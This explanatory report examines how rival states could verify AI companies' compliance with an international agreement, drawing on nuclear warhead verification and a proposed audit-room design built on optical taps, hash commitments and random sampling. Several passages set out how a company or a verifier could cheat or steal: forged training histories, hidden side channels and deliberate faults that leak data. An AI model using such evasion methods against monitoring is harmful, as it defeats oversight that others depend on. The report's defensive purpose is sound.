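One argument against worrying about inspectors is that capable states can already steal from AI companies. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Suppose a rival has some chance of stealing a particular secret this year without inspections. Brief visits by inspectors give it a separate 10 per cent chance, and resident auditors a separate 40 per cent chance.

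| Chance of theft without inspections | With brief visits | With resident auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 60% | 64% | 76% |
| 10% | 19% | 46% |

Even resident auditors add little to the risk of theft if it is almost certain anyway, but they become the main danger if companies can keep most attackers out. The figures are calculated as if hacking and theft through inspections were independent. This probably understates the risk from inspections, since an inspector could tell hackers which server to attack.

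Nobody outside the intelligence services knows which row is realistic. The RAND study and Ding's case suggest that companies' defences have been weak. The alleged distillation campaign suggests that theft is harder than this implies, because Chinese companies that had the weights of the best American models would have less reason to collect those models' answers through customer accounts. This is only a hint, since an intelligence service might steal weights without sharing them with companies, to avoid revealing the theft.

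Companies are also likely to improve their security as their models become more valuable. A monitoring body that adds little risk in its first year could add much more later, when it has become the easiest route to their technology. Some member states would lack first-class hackers, and a seat on the body could give them access they could not have obtained alone.

The opposing argument is that inspections would give a rival a lawful and lasting presence. Ding had to hide his actions and risked prison. An inspector has a legitimate reason to be in the building and to ask how things work. If the company has him removed on suspicion, his government can nominate someone else. A lasting presence matters most for know-how, because researchers keep finding new methods, and a resident auditor could learn each one soon after the company did.

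This argument is strong for a body that places auditors inside laboratories to enforce a research ban, but weak for one that sends inspectors to count chips twice a year. Such a visit would reveal much less than Ding's files did, and a state that wanted the weights would do better to hire hackers or recruit an employee. Network taps and other monitoring equipment fall between these cases, since they could stay in place for years and might be close to the weights. Their risk depends mainly on whether technical protections let the company check what they record, not on the number of inspectors.

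### Why a rival's inspector is different

A company that welcomes METR could reasonably refuse the same access to an inspector from a competing state. METR does not train frontier models, so a secret training method is of little direct use to it. Staff who leaked one would damage METR's reputation and might never get into another laboratory, whereas an inspector's government might promote him for passing the method on.

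The protections in the current arrangements also rely on these incentives. Anthropic can redact a report to keep the architecture of its models from the public, but METR's staff may already know it. Redaction is enough if the only worry is publication, but a rival's inspector does harm as soon as he learns the secret, even if his official report never mentions it. A waiting period before joining a competitor has the same weakness, because an inspector can report secretly to his government without changing jobs.

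Legal remedies are also weaker against international inspectors. A company can sue an American auditor who breaks a contract, and American prosecutors can charge one who steals trade secrets. An international inspector would probably have some immunity from prosecution, as chemical weapons inspectors do, and could go home to a government that refused to extradite him. Even Ding, whom the courts could reach, received less than a year in prison, which would hardly discourage a state that valued the information.

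China, for its part, would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen and paid by an American company, especially if the company could redact the findings. Domestic auditors could still help by preparing records for foreign inspectors, who would then need less time near the company's secrets. But the inspectors would need to be able to test those records themselves, and some tests would require access to the code, data or weights the company wanted to protect.

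## Instruments that give inspectors only a yes or no

Arms control scientists have spent decades looking for a way to test a secret object, usually a nuclear warhead, without revealing anything except the result. A state that has promised to dismantle 100 warheads could hand over 100 fakes and keep the real ones, so inspectors need to know whether each one is real. But anyone who sees inside a warhead learns something about how to build one, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others build one.

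An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and displays only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. The host, whose warhead it measures, must be sure that the equipment reveals nothing secret, while the inspector must be sure that the light shows the true result of a real measurement. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

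These two demands conflict. An inspector who could take the machine apart and read all its data would trust the light completely, but would also learn the warhead's design. A presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, requires total confidence for the host but only "appropriate" confidence for the inspector. Either side can veto the equipment, so the host still has to satisfy the inspector.

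### A neutron detector for Soviet missiles

Inspectors have used one simple radiation check in practice. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two missiles as externally identical, while Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says only that they had the same first stage. Either way, inspectors needed more than a visual check. They could tell the missiles apart with a neutron detector because the plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons, and the SS-20 carried three warheads while the SS-25 carried one.

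The neutron detector used under the INF Treaty didn't need an information barrier, because a crude neutron count reveals little about a warhead's design. The detector could only show which of two known missiles was present, and could not prove that a warhead was genuine. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the monitoring of the treaty, but satellites and other inspections contributed to that monitoring, so its record is weak evidence of how well the detector worked on its own.

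### Three questions about plutonium

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the three parties considered every available measurement and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. Converting the plutonium to a form that held no secrets could have taken decades. Shea reports that the parties decided instead to hide the measurements from inspectors and compare them with public thresholds.

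Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions they settled on:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
- Is there more of it than a mass agreed for the site?

A gamma-ray detector can identify the type of plutonium, because each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies. A neutron counter estimates its mass.

American scientists demonstrated an early barrier of this kind to a Russian delegation. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the visitors chose a sample for the scientists to measure again, and saw the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier.

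The two governments ended the initiative in 2002, declaring the study complete. They never negotiated the agreements needed to use its methods. In VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar in Vienna, Shea and a former IAEA lawyer call this a lost opportunity. Mayhew thinks the unsettled questions, including who would check the equipment and who would pay, could have been resolved, but political interest ran out before the technical work was finished. He concludes that scientists should develop verification methods before governments want a treaty.

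Russian and American laboratories carried on without the IAEA. In June 2009, 13 years after the project began, they demonstrated a working prototype called AVNG at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons centre. Its thresholds were 2 kilograms of plutonium and a plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 ratio of 0.1. A lower ratio makes plutonium more suitable for weapons. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes tests on containers whose contents both sides already knew.

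| Contents | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

The lights were correct every time, including for an imitation that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The machine also shut down safely when the operators opened a door or cut the power. The three days of tests did not include a fourth plutonium source that the scientists had made with a mass of 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10. Those values are right at the two thresholds, where mistakes are most likely.

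The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area where the machine was, spoke to the operators by telephone and watched a video of the tests each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular times, and gave them unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on camera. These precautions helped show that the video matched the day's tests, but they did not show what the electronics were doing.

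A dishonest host might build a machine that worked properly on test samples but always showed a green light for weapons. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes a design meant to prevent this. AVNG had an open mode, which displayed all the data from unclassified samples, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. One computer made the measurements, while another read a mark on the container and set how much to display. Data could travel only from the measuring computer to the other one, so the measuring computer could not detect which mode was in use and had to treat every container alike. But the Americans had not built the machine, and a hidden connection between the computers would defeat this design.

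### The British and Norwegian exercises

Norway and the United Kingdom began a joint project in 2007 to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify another's disarmament. In their early exercises they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and the United Kingdom the inspector. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that an exercise in Norway in June 2009 included the first field test of two jointly designed barrier prototypes.

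A later exercise, in December 2010, went less smoothly. Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site to plan how they would seal a container and measure its contents. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) recounts that the hosts refused, for security reasons, to explain how the container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals or detector would work on it. They left with an incomplete picture of the building and doubts about whether the host could fake a measurement. Even with a perfect barrier, inspectors learn only about the object in front of the sensor.

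The two countries' barrier was a light, battery-powered device, made from ordinary electronic parts, that checked whether plutonium was weapons-grade. They tested it in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 against internationally recognised standards.

They also wrote its software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, to compare how easily an inspector could check each version. Ada is fairly easy to read, but a program called a compiler must translate it for the chip. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to the chip's own instructions, so less can go wrong in translation. Norway and the United Kingdom call the device a research tool and warn that using it in real inspections would be difficult.

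### How a matching object gives a flat result

Glaser and colleagues point out another weakness of yes-or-no questions about plutonium. A host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. For example, a 2.1-kilogram lump of weapons-grade plutonium would turn all three of AVNG's lights green even though it is not a warhead. This would be a serious problem for an inspector counting warheads, though not for one who was only monitoring plutonium.

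They proposed comparing each warhead with a reference warhead that the inspectors already believe to be genuine. To keep the design secret, they borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. They illustrate it with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same secret, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she has been honest. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If Bob counts 731 marbles in both, he knows that the bags matched, but not how many marbles were in them.

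The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam passes through the object and strikes a row of detectors behind it, and dense parts let fewer neutrons through. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics, and the bubbles stay until someone compresses the gel. The host can therefore add bubbles in advance without an inspector watching.

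Suppose an empty beam produces 100 bubbles in each detector. The host measures a genuine warhead in private, then preloads each detector with as many bubbles as the warhead will prevent. The numbers in this table are invented and leave out random variation.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 30 | 60 | 45 | 20 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 70 | 40 | 55 | 80 |
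| **Total the inspector sees** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Added by a fake with a lighter core | 70 | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **100** | **120** | **100** | **100** |

With a genuine warhead, every detector reads 100, the same as with no preload and no warhead. The inspector already knew that number, so he learns nothing about the design. The fake makes detector 2 read 120.

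The host could try to hide the fake by preloading detector 2 with 40 bubbles instead of 60. To prevent this, the inspector waits until the host has prepared all the detectors, then decides at random which set goes with which object. If the host has made one set for the reference warhead and one for the fake, the inspector has an even chance of swapping them. After a swap, detector 2 would show 120 bubbles for the fake and 80 for the reference warhead. The host has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection for five rounds, which is consistent with the 95 per cent confidence that Glaser (2015) gives for that number of rounds.

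A neutron count that averages 100 will typically vary at random by about 10, so a single reading of 120 could be due to chance. With ten times as many neutrons, the fake would give 1,200 where the inspector expected 1,000, and the typical variation would be only about 32.

The variation could also leak secrets. If the host put exactly 60 bubbles in detector 2 every time, only the 40 from the warhead would vary. An inspector who saw many results could work out from their spread how many neutrons the warhead let through. The preload therefore has to vary randomly too, so that the total always varies as an ordinary count averaging 100 would.

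### The test with metal cubes

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) reported that, in simulations, the method could detect missing material while revealing "zero information". Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tested it in a laboratory at Princeton, as described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood to stand in for a warhead, and used seven detectors. They combined ten exposures of about four minutes each, for an expected total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector.

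When the object matched the reference, the totals varied no more than chance would explain. The researchers then tried four alterations, and the test clearly detected three of them: swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing a steel cube. The fourth, replacing one steel cube with aluminium, was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a result at least that unusual about 1.3 per cent of the time, so an inspector who allowed false alarms in only 1 per cent of tests would have accepted the fake.

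The experiment used no nuclear material, one beam energy and one viewing angle. In the full method, the inspector would choose several energies and angles, with enough random choices to deter cheating. Philippe and colleagues calculate that a host with one reference and nine fakes could escape detection in a round 19 per cent of the time if each mismatch had a 10 per cent chance of passing. More rounds would reduce that chance.

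In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, identified two larger problems. The method proves only that objects match, and if all the host's "warheads" were empty containers, they would match. Inspectors therefore need a reference they know to be genuine, perhaps taken from a deployed missile, and they have to guard it between inspections.

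Mistakes can also reveal the design. If the neutron beam failed to switch on, the inspector in the example would see 30, 60, 45 and 20, and could subtract each from 100 to recover the warhead's image. A slight misalignment would reveal less, but the information could build up over many tests. Philippe and colleagues present leakage after cheating as a deterrent to the host, but an honest host whose equipment fails would leak information too.

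In Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, Glaser raised the related question of whether anyone can distinguish a fresh bubble from a preloaded one. If so, an inspector could separate the two and see the secret image. In the cube experiment, the researchers assumed the inspector could see only the number of bubbles.

### MIT's secret foil

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a different method in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead and strikes a foil behind it. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own energies, so a warhead with more plutonium-239 lets fewer photons at that isotope's energies reach the plutonium-239 in the foil. The foil gives off a weaker signal at those energies as a result.

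The host chooses what the foil is made of and keeps it secret. Inspectors compare the signal when the reference warhead is in the beam with the signal when the other warhead is. If the signals match, the warheads probably match too. But inspectors cannot work out a warhead's contents from the signal, because the same weak signal could come from a thick foil behind a warhead with a lot of plutonium or a thin foil behind one with little. The foil scrambles the information before it reaches a detector, so the host has less reason to worry about what the inspectors' electronics record. Inspectors still have to be sure that the host used the same foil both times.

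*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) applied a similar idea to neutrons, using simulations to compare objects such as hollow spheres, and experiments followed. In I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*, Karl van Bibber, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley who was not part of the group, calls the work promising but says the tests detected the wrong isotopes more easily than the wrong shape. He recommends trying the methods at a national laboratory.

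### Hidden functions in the electronics

Methods that scramble or cancel the secret before measuring it became attractive because nobody had solved how to trust the electronics in an ordinary information barrier. Geelhood (2001) describes how a host could hide a function that changes the result when the machine receives a secret signal. The machine would pass every ordinary test because the inspectors would not know what signal to send. An inspector could also hide a function that stores or transmits the secret measurements, much as American technicians apparently hid antennas in the camera relays in Iraq.

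Letting one side supply the machine does not help much. Mayhew explains that if the IAEA had provided it, the United States or Russia would have examined it by undisclosed methods and might have refused to return it or to explain what was wrong. If they had approved it, the IAEA would have had to make sure they had not altered it. Shea expected each machine to come from the country where inspectors would use it, and he called authentication the agency's most challenging task. The three parties eventually agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could do so.

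Random selection can help inspectors guard against tampering. Suppose the host makes 20 identical circuit boards and tampers with one. If the inspectors pick one board at random for the machine and take the other 19 home, they have only a 5 per cent chance of installing the bad one. If the host tampers with all 20, the inspectors have 19 chances to discover it. But they have to recognise the tampering, which is difficult in a modern chip with billions of transistors. They also cannot safely take home a board that has already measured a warhead, because it might still hold secret data. Marleau and colleagues point out that a bubble detector has an advantage here, because the host can hand it over after a successful test without revealing anything.

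*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that processes the secret data and the inspector supply the software that runs on it. Each side would also have its own equipment for receiving the result. Neither side would control the whole machine, although the inspector's software would still depend on the host's chip.

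In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton built an information barrier using the 6502, the 1970s processor in the Apple II home computer. The chip is unlikely to contain a hidden function because its designers could hardly have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. Experts can also examine the layout of its few thousand transistors under a microscope, and inspectors can buy old chips from many sellers. However, someone could still swap the chip for a modern imitation or tamper with another part of the machine.

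### What would work in a data centre

An AI monitoring body could likewise agree in advance on the few answers its equipment may give, and let engineers from rival states design the equipment together from simple parts. It could also let inspectors choose what to check after the company has prepared its records, just as they choose among preloaded detectors. Marleau and colleagues consider this late choice valuable whatever detector the inspectors use. MIRI applies similar principles in its proposed system for data centres, which uses analogue parts that both sides can inspect instead of a digital chip that both would have to trust.

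The measurements themselves are harder to transfer to AI. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear inspectors can measure physical properties against objective standards, but that nobody has an equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Power readings are physical measurements, but inspectors can use them, like the neutron detector, to answer only a narrow question.

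Comparing a model with an approved reference is in one respect easier than comparing two warheads, because copies of a file either match exactly or don't, with no random variation to allow for. But a company may update its model every week, while a warhead's physical signature changes little between inspections. Every permitted update would fail an exact comparison until someone approved a new reference. A looser comparison would let small updates through, but a small change to the weights can also remove a model's safeguards.

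Workloads change even faster, and MIRI expects a monitoring system to check millions of them a day. AVNG only had to compare a few measurements with fixed thresholds, but an AI barrier might have to repeat part of a computing job to check whether it was permitted. That would require powerful modern chips, the parts inspectors find hardest to trust. Bubble detectors cannot read computer files, and old processors are far too slow. A 6502 running at a million cycles a second and using 100 cycles per byte would take more than six years to check one two-terabyte file of model weights.

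## Checking a data centre without taking its data out

In a June 2026 working paper, Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way for rival states to check AI computing without trusting each other's chips. Each state uses its own computers, which check one another's results. Simple optical parts control what passes between the computers, and both states can inspect these parts. The secret data never leave the company's building, even in encrypted form.

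Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the inspected government works with all its domestic companies to break the agreement unnoticed, while the verifier is a rival government working with its own companies to steal weights, code and training data. The paper is a draft in which Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes, and nobody has built the whole system.

### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public formula that turns any amount of data, from a word to a whole model, into a hash, a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the data from the hash, or to find two sets of data with the same hash.

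Suppose a company gives a verifier the hash of a document today. The verifier can't read the document from the hash, but if the company hands over the document next year, the verifier can hash it and confirm that it is the same one. The first hash is called a commitment because it fixes the document's contents without revealing them.

A hash does not hide data that someone can guess. A verifier who suspected that a company was using a particular public data set could hash that data set and look for a match. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related system that hashes traffic after the company has encrypted it, which should prevent this kind of guessing.

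### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose Country B wants to check the company in Country A, and the agreement lets the company run only approved models. A customer asks one of these models to summarise a contract.

Requests reach the model as pulses of light in a glass fibre, which is the only connection between a group of a few hundred AI chips and the outside world. A passive optical splitter, made by fusing the cores of two fibres, sends a copy of each request and each answer into a second fibre. The splitter has no electronics, so inspectors from either side can check it under a microscope.

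The second fibre leads to a hashing device that Country B trusts. A thief would want to compromise this device, because everything on the link reaches it, including the model's weights whenever operators load them. Cankaya therefore wants fixed circuits with no software to hack. The device divides the traffic into blocks, hashes each block and sends out only the hashes. It doesn't add timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen data. Each side records for itself when the hashes arrive.

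Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the device's circuits can be simple enough to inspect if a separate group of computers does the complicated checking. The device also protects Country B. Cankaya writes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that it must erase anything in the traffic that nobody could verify later, such as single-use numbers in the data's address labels. The company could otherwise use these to smuggle out the results of banned work.

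Another splitter gives the company a copy of the device's output. The company hashes its own record of the traffic and compares every result with the device's, so it would notice the first false hash. A device rigged to leak a two-terabyte model would have to send more than 60 billion false hashes, because each 256-bit hash holds only 32 bytes.

The light could also carry hidden data in slight changes of colour or timing. Company equipment therefore reads the hashes and sends them on with its own laser, in batches or at random intervals. Country B may fear that the company will alter the hashes before resending them, so another splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to Country B's device for comparison.

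The company stores the request and the answer on site, unless it can regenerate them exactly. It also keeps a manifest, a list of what each run of hashes represents. Country B has only the hashes, although it can get some idea of how busy the site is by counting them.

Weeks later, Country B picks some hashes at random and challenges the company to account for them. The challenge travels along a one-way link into the sealed audit room, an isolated set of computers inside the company's data centre. The link has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end, so nothing in the room can reply along the same fibre. The company uses splitters to check that no light travels backwards.

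The room holds three small groups of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The company sends in the stored request and answer, the model's weights, and the settings needed to repeat the work. Splitters give all three groups the same data. Each group checks the stored data against the hashes, so the company cannot substitute a harmless request for the real one.

Each group then runs the request again. This takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. A small, simple computer gives the chips the request but withholds the original answer, then compares their result with it. Withholding the answer prevents a tampered chip from repeating it instead of doing the calculation.

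Finally, each group checks that the model is on the approved list and, if the agreement bans certain uses, screens the content. A verdict leaves the room only if the groups agree, and it goes through the same kind of double-checked link as the hashes. If the groups find no problem, the verdict may contain only the hashes that Country B asked about. Country B has not received the contract or the weights, even though its computers have processed both.

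A check can go wrong in three ways:

- The company can't produce the original data, or the data do not match the hash. The company has failed the challenge.
- The repeated calculation gives a different answer. The company may have lied about the work or the settings, or there may be a technical fault, so the two sides investigate.
- The three groups of computers disagree. Nothing leaves the room, and the two sides investigate the disagreement.

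### Three ways out for a thief

Cankaya considers three routes by which a malicious verifier could get secrets out: the outgoing link, side channels, and compromised inspectors or guards.

The outgoing link is the best protected, because each correct output has only one possible value, which the company can also calculate. Country B could still leak a small amount of information by making its computers disagree on purpose. Each deliberate fault would convey one bit, so Cankaya wants an agreed limit on faults.

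Side channels are harder to close. A computer gives off radio waves and sound and draws power, and a malicious one could vary any of these to send a message. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes combining enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the monitored computers.

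In the main halls, where the worry is that the company will smuggle out results, Cankaya thinks holding hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. The audit room needs a far stricter limit because, at one kilobit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years to leak, but a 3,000-character page of notes on a training method would take only 24 seconds. Cankaya accepts practically no leakage from this room to the verifier. The room's equipment might fill only three server racks, which makes heavy guarding affordable.

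People could also carry data out. Cankaya suggests inspection teams with diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another, and continuous monitoring of who enters and what equipment they touch. The company would also need to keep or destroy used hashing devices, because one with hidden memory might hold a copy of the weights. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with circuit boards that have measured a warhead. Because computers do the auditing, inspectors do not need to read code or question engineers, which would be the easiest way for them to learn training methods.

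These protections aim to make theft too risky rather than impossible. Cankaya assumes that both sides want to avoid getting caught. Cheating then isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, is greater than the gain. If the gain from stealing a model were half the loss from exposure, the probability of detection would have to exceed 50 per cent.

This reasoning works well for a violation that has to continue for months, because the violator must escape detection every time. It is weaker for theft, which only has to succeed once. Cankaya also acknowledges that a state could practise its attack in secret on a replica of the system.

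### What random checks can prove

Repeating every request would take at least as much computing as answering them did, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a share p of all requests break the rules and the verifier checks n requests, the probability that every check comes back clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate of cheating consistent with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence. This rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

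| Checks, all clean | Cheating is below (95% confidence) | Chance of catching cheating in 1% of requests | Chance of catching cheating in 0.1% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% |

The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. In an example Cankaya uses, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day. Checking 300 of those requests, or one in 57 million, would limit cheating to about 1 per cent. But 1 per cent is still 170 million requests a day. That much cheating might be tolerable under a limit on computing, but not under a ban on helping people design biological weapons, where a few answers could do great harm.

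The arithmetic also depends on several assumptions:

- All the traffic passes through the hashing devices. The sample says nothing about a hidden cable or a secret data centre.
- The company cannot predict which requests the verifier will choose, and has committed to its records before the choice.
- A check always recognises a violation. If it recognises only half of them, 300 clean checks limit cheating to 2 per cent, not 1 per cent.
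- Requests need similar amounts of computing. A company could hide a lot of work in a few enormous requests, so it would be safer to sample in proportion to the computing used.

The company also benefits from a random choice, since Country B might otherwise keep asking for the most valuable data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses coin-flip protocols to generate random numbers. In a typical version, each side commits to a secret number with a hash, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither side can control the result.

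If one honest check in 1,000 failed because of a technical fault, 300 checks a day would produce about nine false alarms a month. Treating each as a violation would wreck the agreement, but dismissing them would let cheats blame real violations on technical faults. Cankaya wants the usual faults to be identified in advance through testing, and the rest to be investigated through an agreed series of steps. Those steps would involve disclosing more information, so a verifier who wanted secrets would have a reason to cause false alarms.

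Sampling protects customers well because the audit room receives only a tiny share of their requests, but it does not protect the weights in the same way, since repeating even one request requires the whole model.

### Checking a training run

A training run takes too long to repeat in full, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking it in pieces. The company saves copies of the weights during training, and the verifier repeats the work between two consecutive copies chosen at random.

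Suppose 50,000 chips trained a model for 90 days and the company saved the weights every hour. An audit room with 500 similar chips would need 100 hours to repeat one of the 2,160 hour-long segments, and more than three years to repeat 300. If the company saved the weights every minute, the room could repeat 300 of the minute-long segments in three weeks. But the company would have to store about 130,000 copies of the weights (260 petabytes at two terabytes each) or regenerate them on demand.

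Recording the traffic is also harder. Baker and colleagues estimate that chips exchange so much data during training that a network tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Cankaya proposes either recording random samples of this traffic or drawing the monitored boundary around the whole training cluster, so that the traffic never crosses it.

A dishonest company could also invent a history for a model that it had trained in a forbidden way. Baker and colleagues describe how it could join parts of different training runs so that only the joins would look wrong. If there were one join among 2,160 segments, checking 300 at random would find it only 14 per cent of the time, so they recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment. The company might also write code that appears to train the model but loads finished weights hidden in the training data.

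One defence is to make the starting weights and the order of the training data verifiably random, which stops a company from arranging the data to produce the result it wants. This does not work when the model generates new data during training. The gap is important because developers use this method to train models to reason. Baker and colleagues hope other tests can fill it, but in 2025 they found only limited experiments on any of these defences.

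If the agreement only requires the verifier to distinguish training from serving users, the limits on chip connections that Scher and Thiergart describe may be enough and would reveal less. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits told the two apart.

### Getting the same answer twice

Even an honest company may struggle to reproduce its own results. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that keeps four digits and adds 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. AI chips do huge numbers of additions in an order that depends on the hardware and software. A tiny difference in a total can change one word of an answer and then every word after it.

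Cankaya thinks a company can solve this by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the way it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests the chips processed together. Only that number changes during normal use. Other hardware can then use the record to imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this with software that is not yet designed for speed, on Qwen3 4B, a model with about four billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have.

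One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software takes about 10,000 times as much computing power as using the chip. The figure may differ for Cankaya's method, which imitates only part of what the chip does. Even at 10,000 times, repeating 300 average requests would take as much computing power as three million ordinary requests, less than 0.02 per cent of the daily total in Cankaya's example. Repeating training segments would be infeasible at that ratio.

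Another option is to accept small differences. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts each part of the output. Better predictions leave less room in the output for hidden results from banned work.

Models that use the internet are harder to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that their system cannot verify such work by itself, because a model could use outside tools to send data out or bring data in. Recordings of what websites returned would let an audit room repeat the model's part of the work, but not the websites' part, so a supposed search engine might be a hidden computer doing banned work. This is a serious limitation because AI agents now do so many tasks with outside tools.

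### Whose room and whose computers

The company will probably object most to its weights entering a room that contains a rival's computer. Country B insists on having its own computer there because it will not believe a verdict from anyone else's. Cankaya acknowledges that the room gives hackers more opportunities than the hashing devices do because its computers have to run complicated programs.

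Erasing the rival's computers afterwards would help. Cankaya describes filling a machine's memory with random data and asking for pieces of it back, to show that no space is left for anything else. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of AI chips, and hours for the disks. But this method would not reveal extra memory that the manufacturer had hidden, so the company would still have to stop the computers from leaving.

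Baker and colleagues divide the responsibilities differently. In their "trusted cluster", which could be at a separate site, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers, while the inspected party controls everything that leaves. The inspected party searches people on the way out, supervises the operators, checks what appears on their screens and blocks radio signals, perhaps by enclosing the room in metal. Someone might bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues point out that a company already takes that risk in its own data centres.

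Harack and colleagues propose sending the secret data, encrypted, to a neutral-territory data centre that both states have inspected and continue to monitor. Computers there would compare the data with earlier hash commitments, run the tests and delete the data. In one version, security features built into AI chips produce the commitments; in another, network equipment does, much as in Cankaya's design.

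| | Cankaya's audit room | Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster | Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the secret data go | A room in the company's building | Possibly a separate site | Neutral territory |
| Whose computers read them | Each side's own, plus a third party's | The verifier's | Shared machines that both sides have inspected |
| What the company must trust | The optical parts, the walls and its guards | Its control of everything that leaves | The shared machines and the site's security |
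| What the verifier must trust | Its own computers, and that no traffic avoids the hashing devices | Its own computers and staff | The shared machines and the site's security |

Cankaya's design requires the least trust in shared electronics, but every inspected site may need its own audit room, and each room is another place where secrets could leak. A few shared centres would be easier to guard, but the data would have to be sent to them, and a thief could copy the encrypted data on the way and steal the key later.

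Harack and colleagues also consider admitting human experts when automatic tests are inconclusive. The experts would report only one bit per judgement, but they would remember what they had seen. Precautions range from banning them from working for any government or leading AI company for several years to having them live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

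Their report also proposes encrypting a newly trained model with keys from both sides, so that the company could not use it until it had passed inspection. This would discourage the company from delaying the checks, but it would also let a rival hold up the company's product by withholding its key.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of monitoring: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could detect a violation without the others. Interviews and intelligence might also find secret data centres, which an audit room cannot do.

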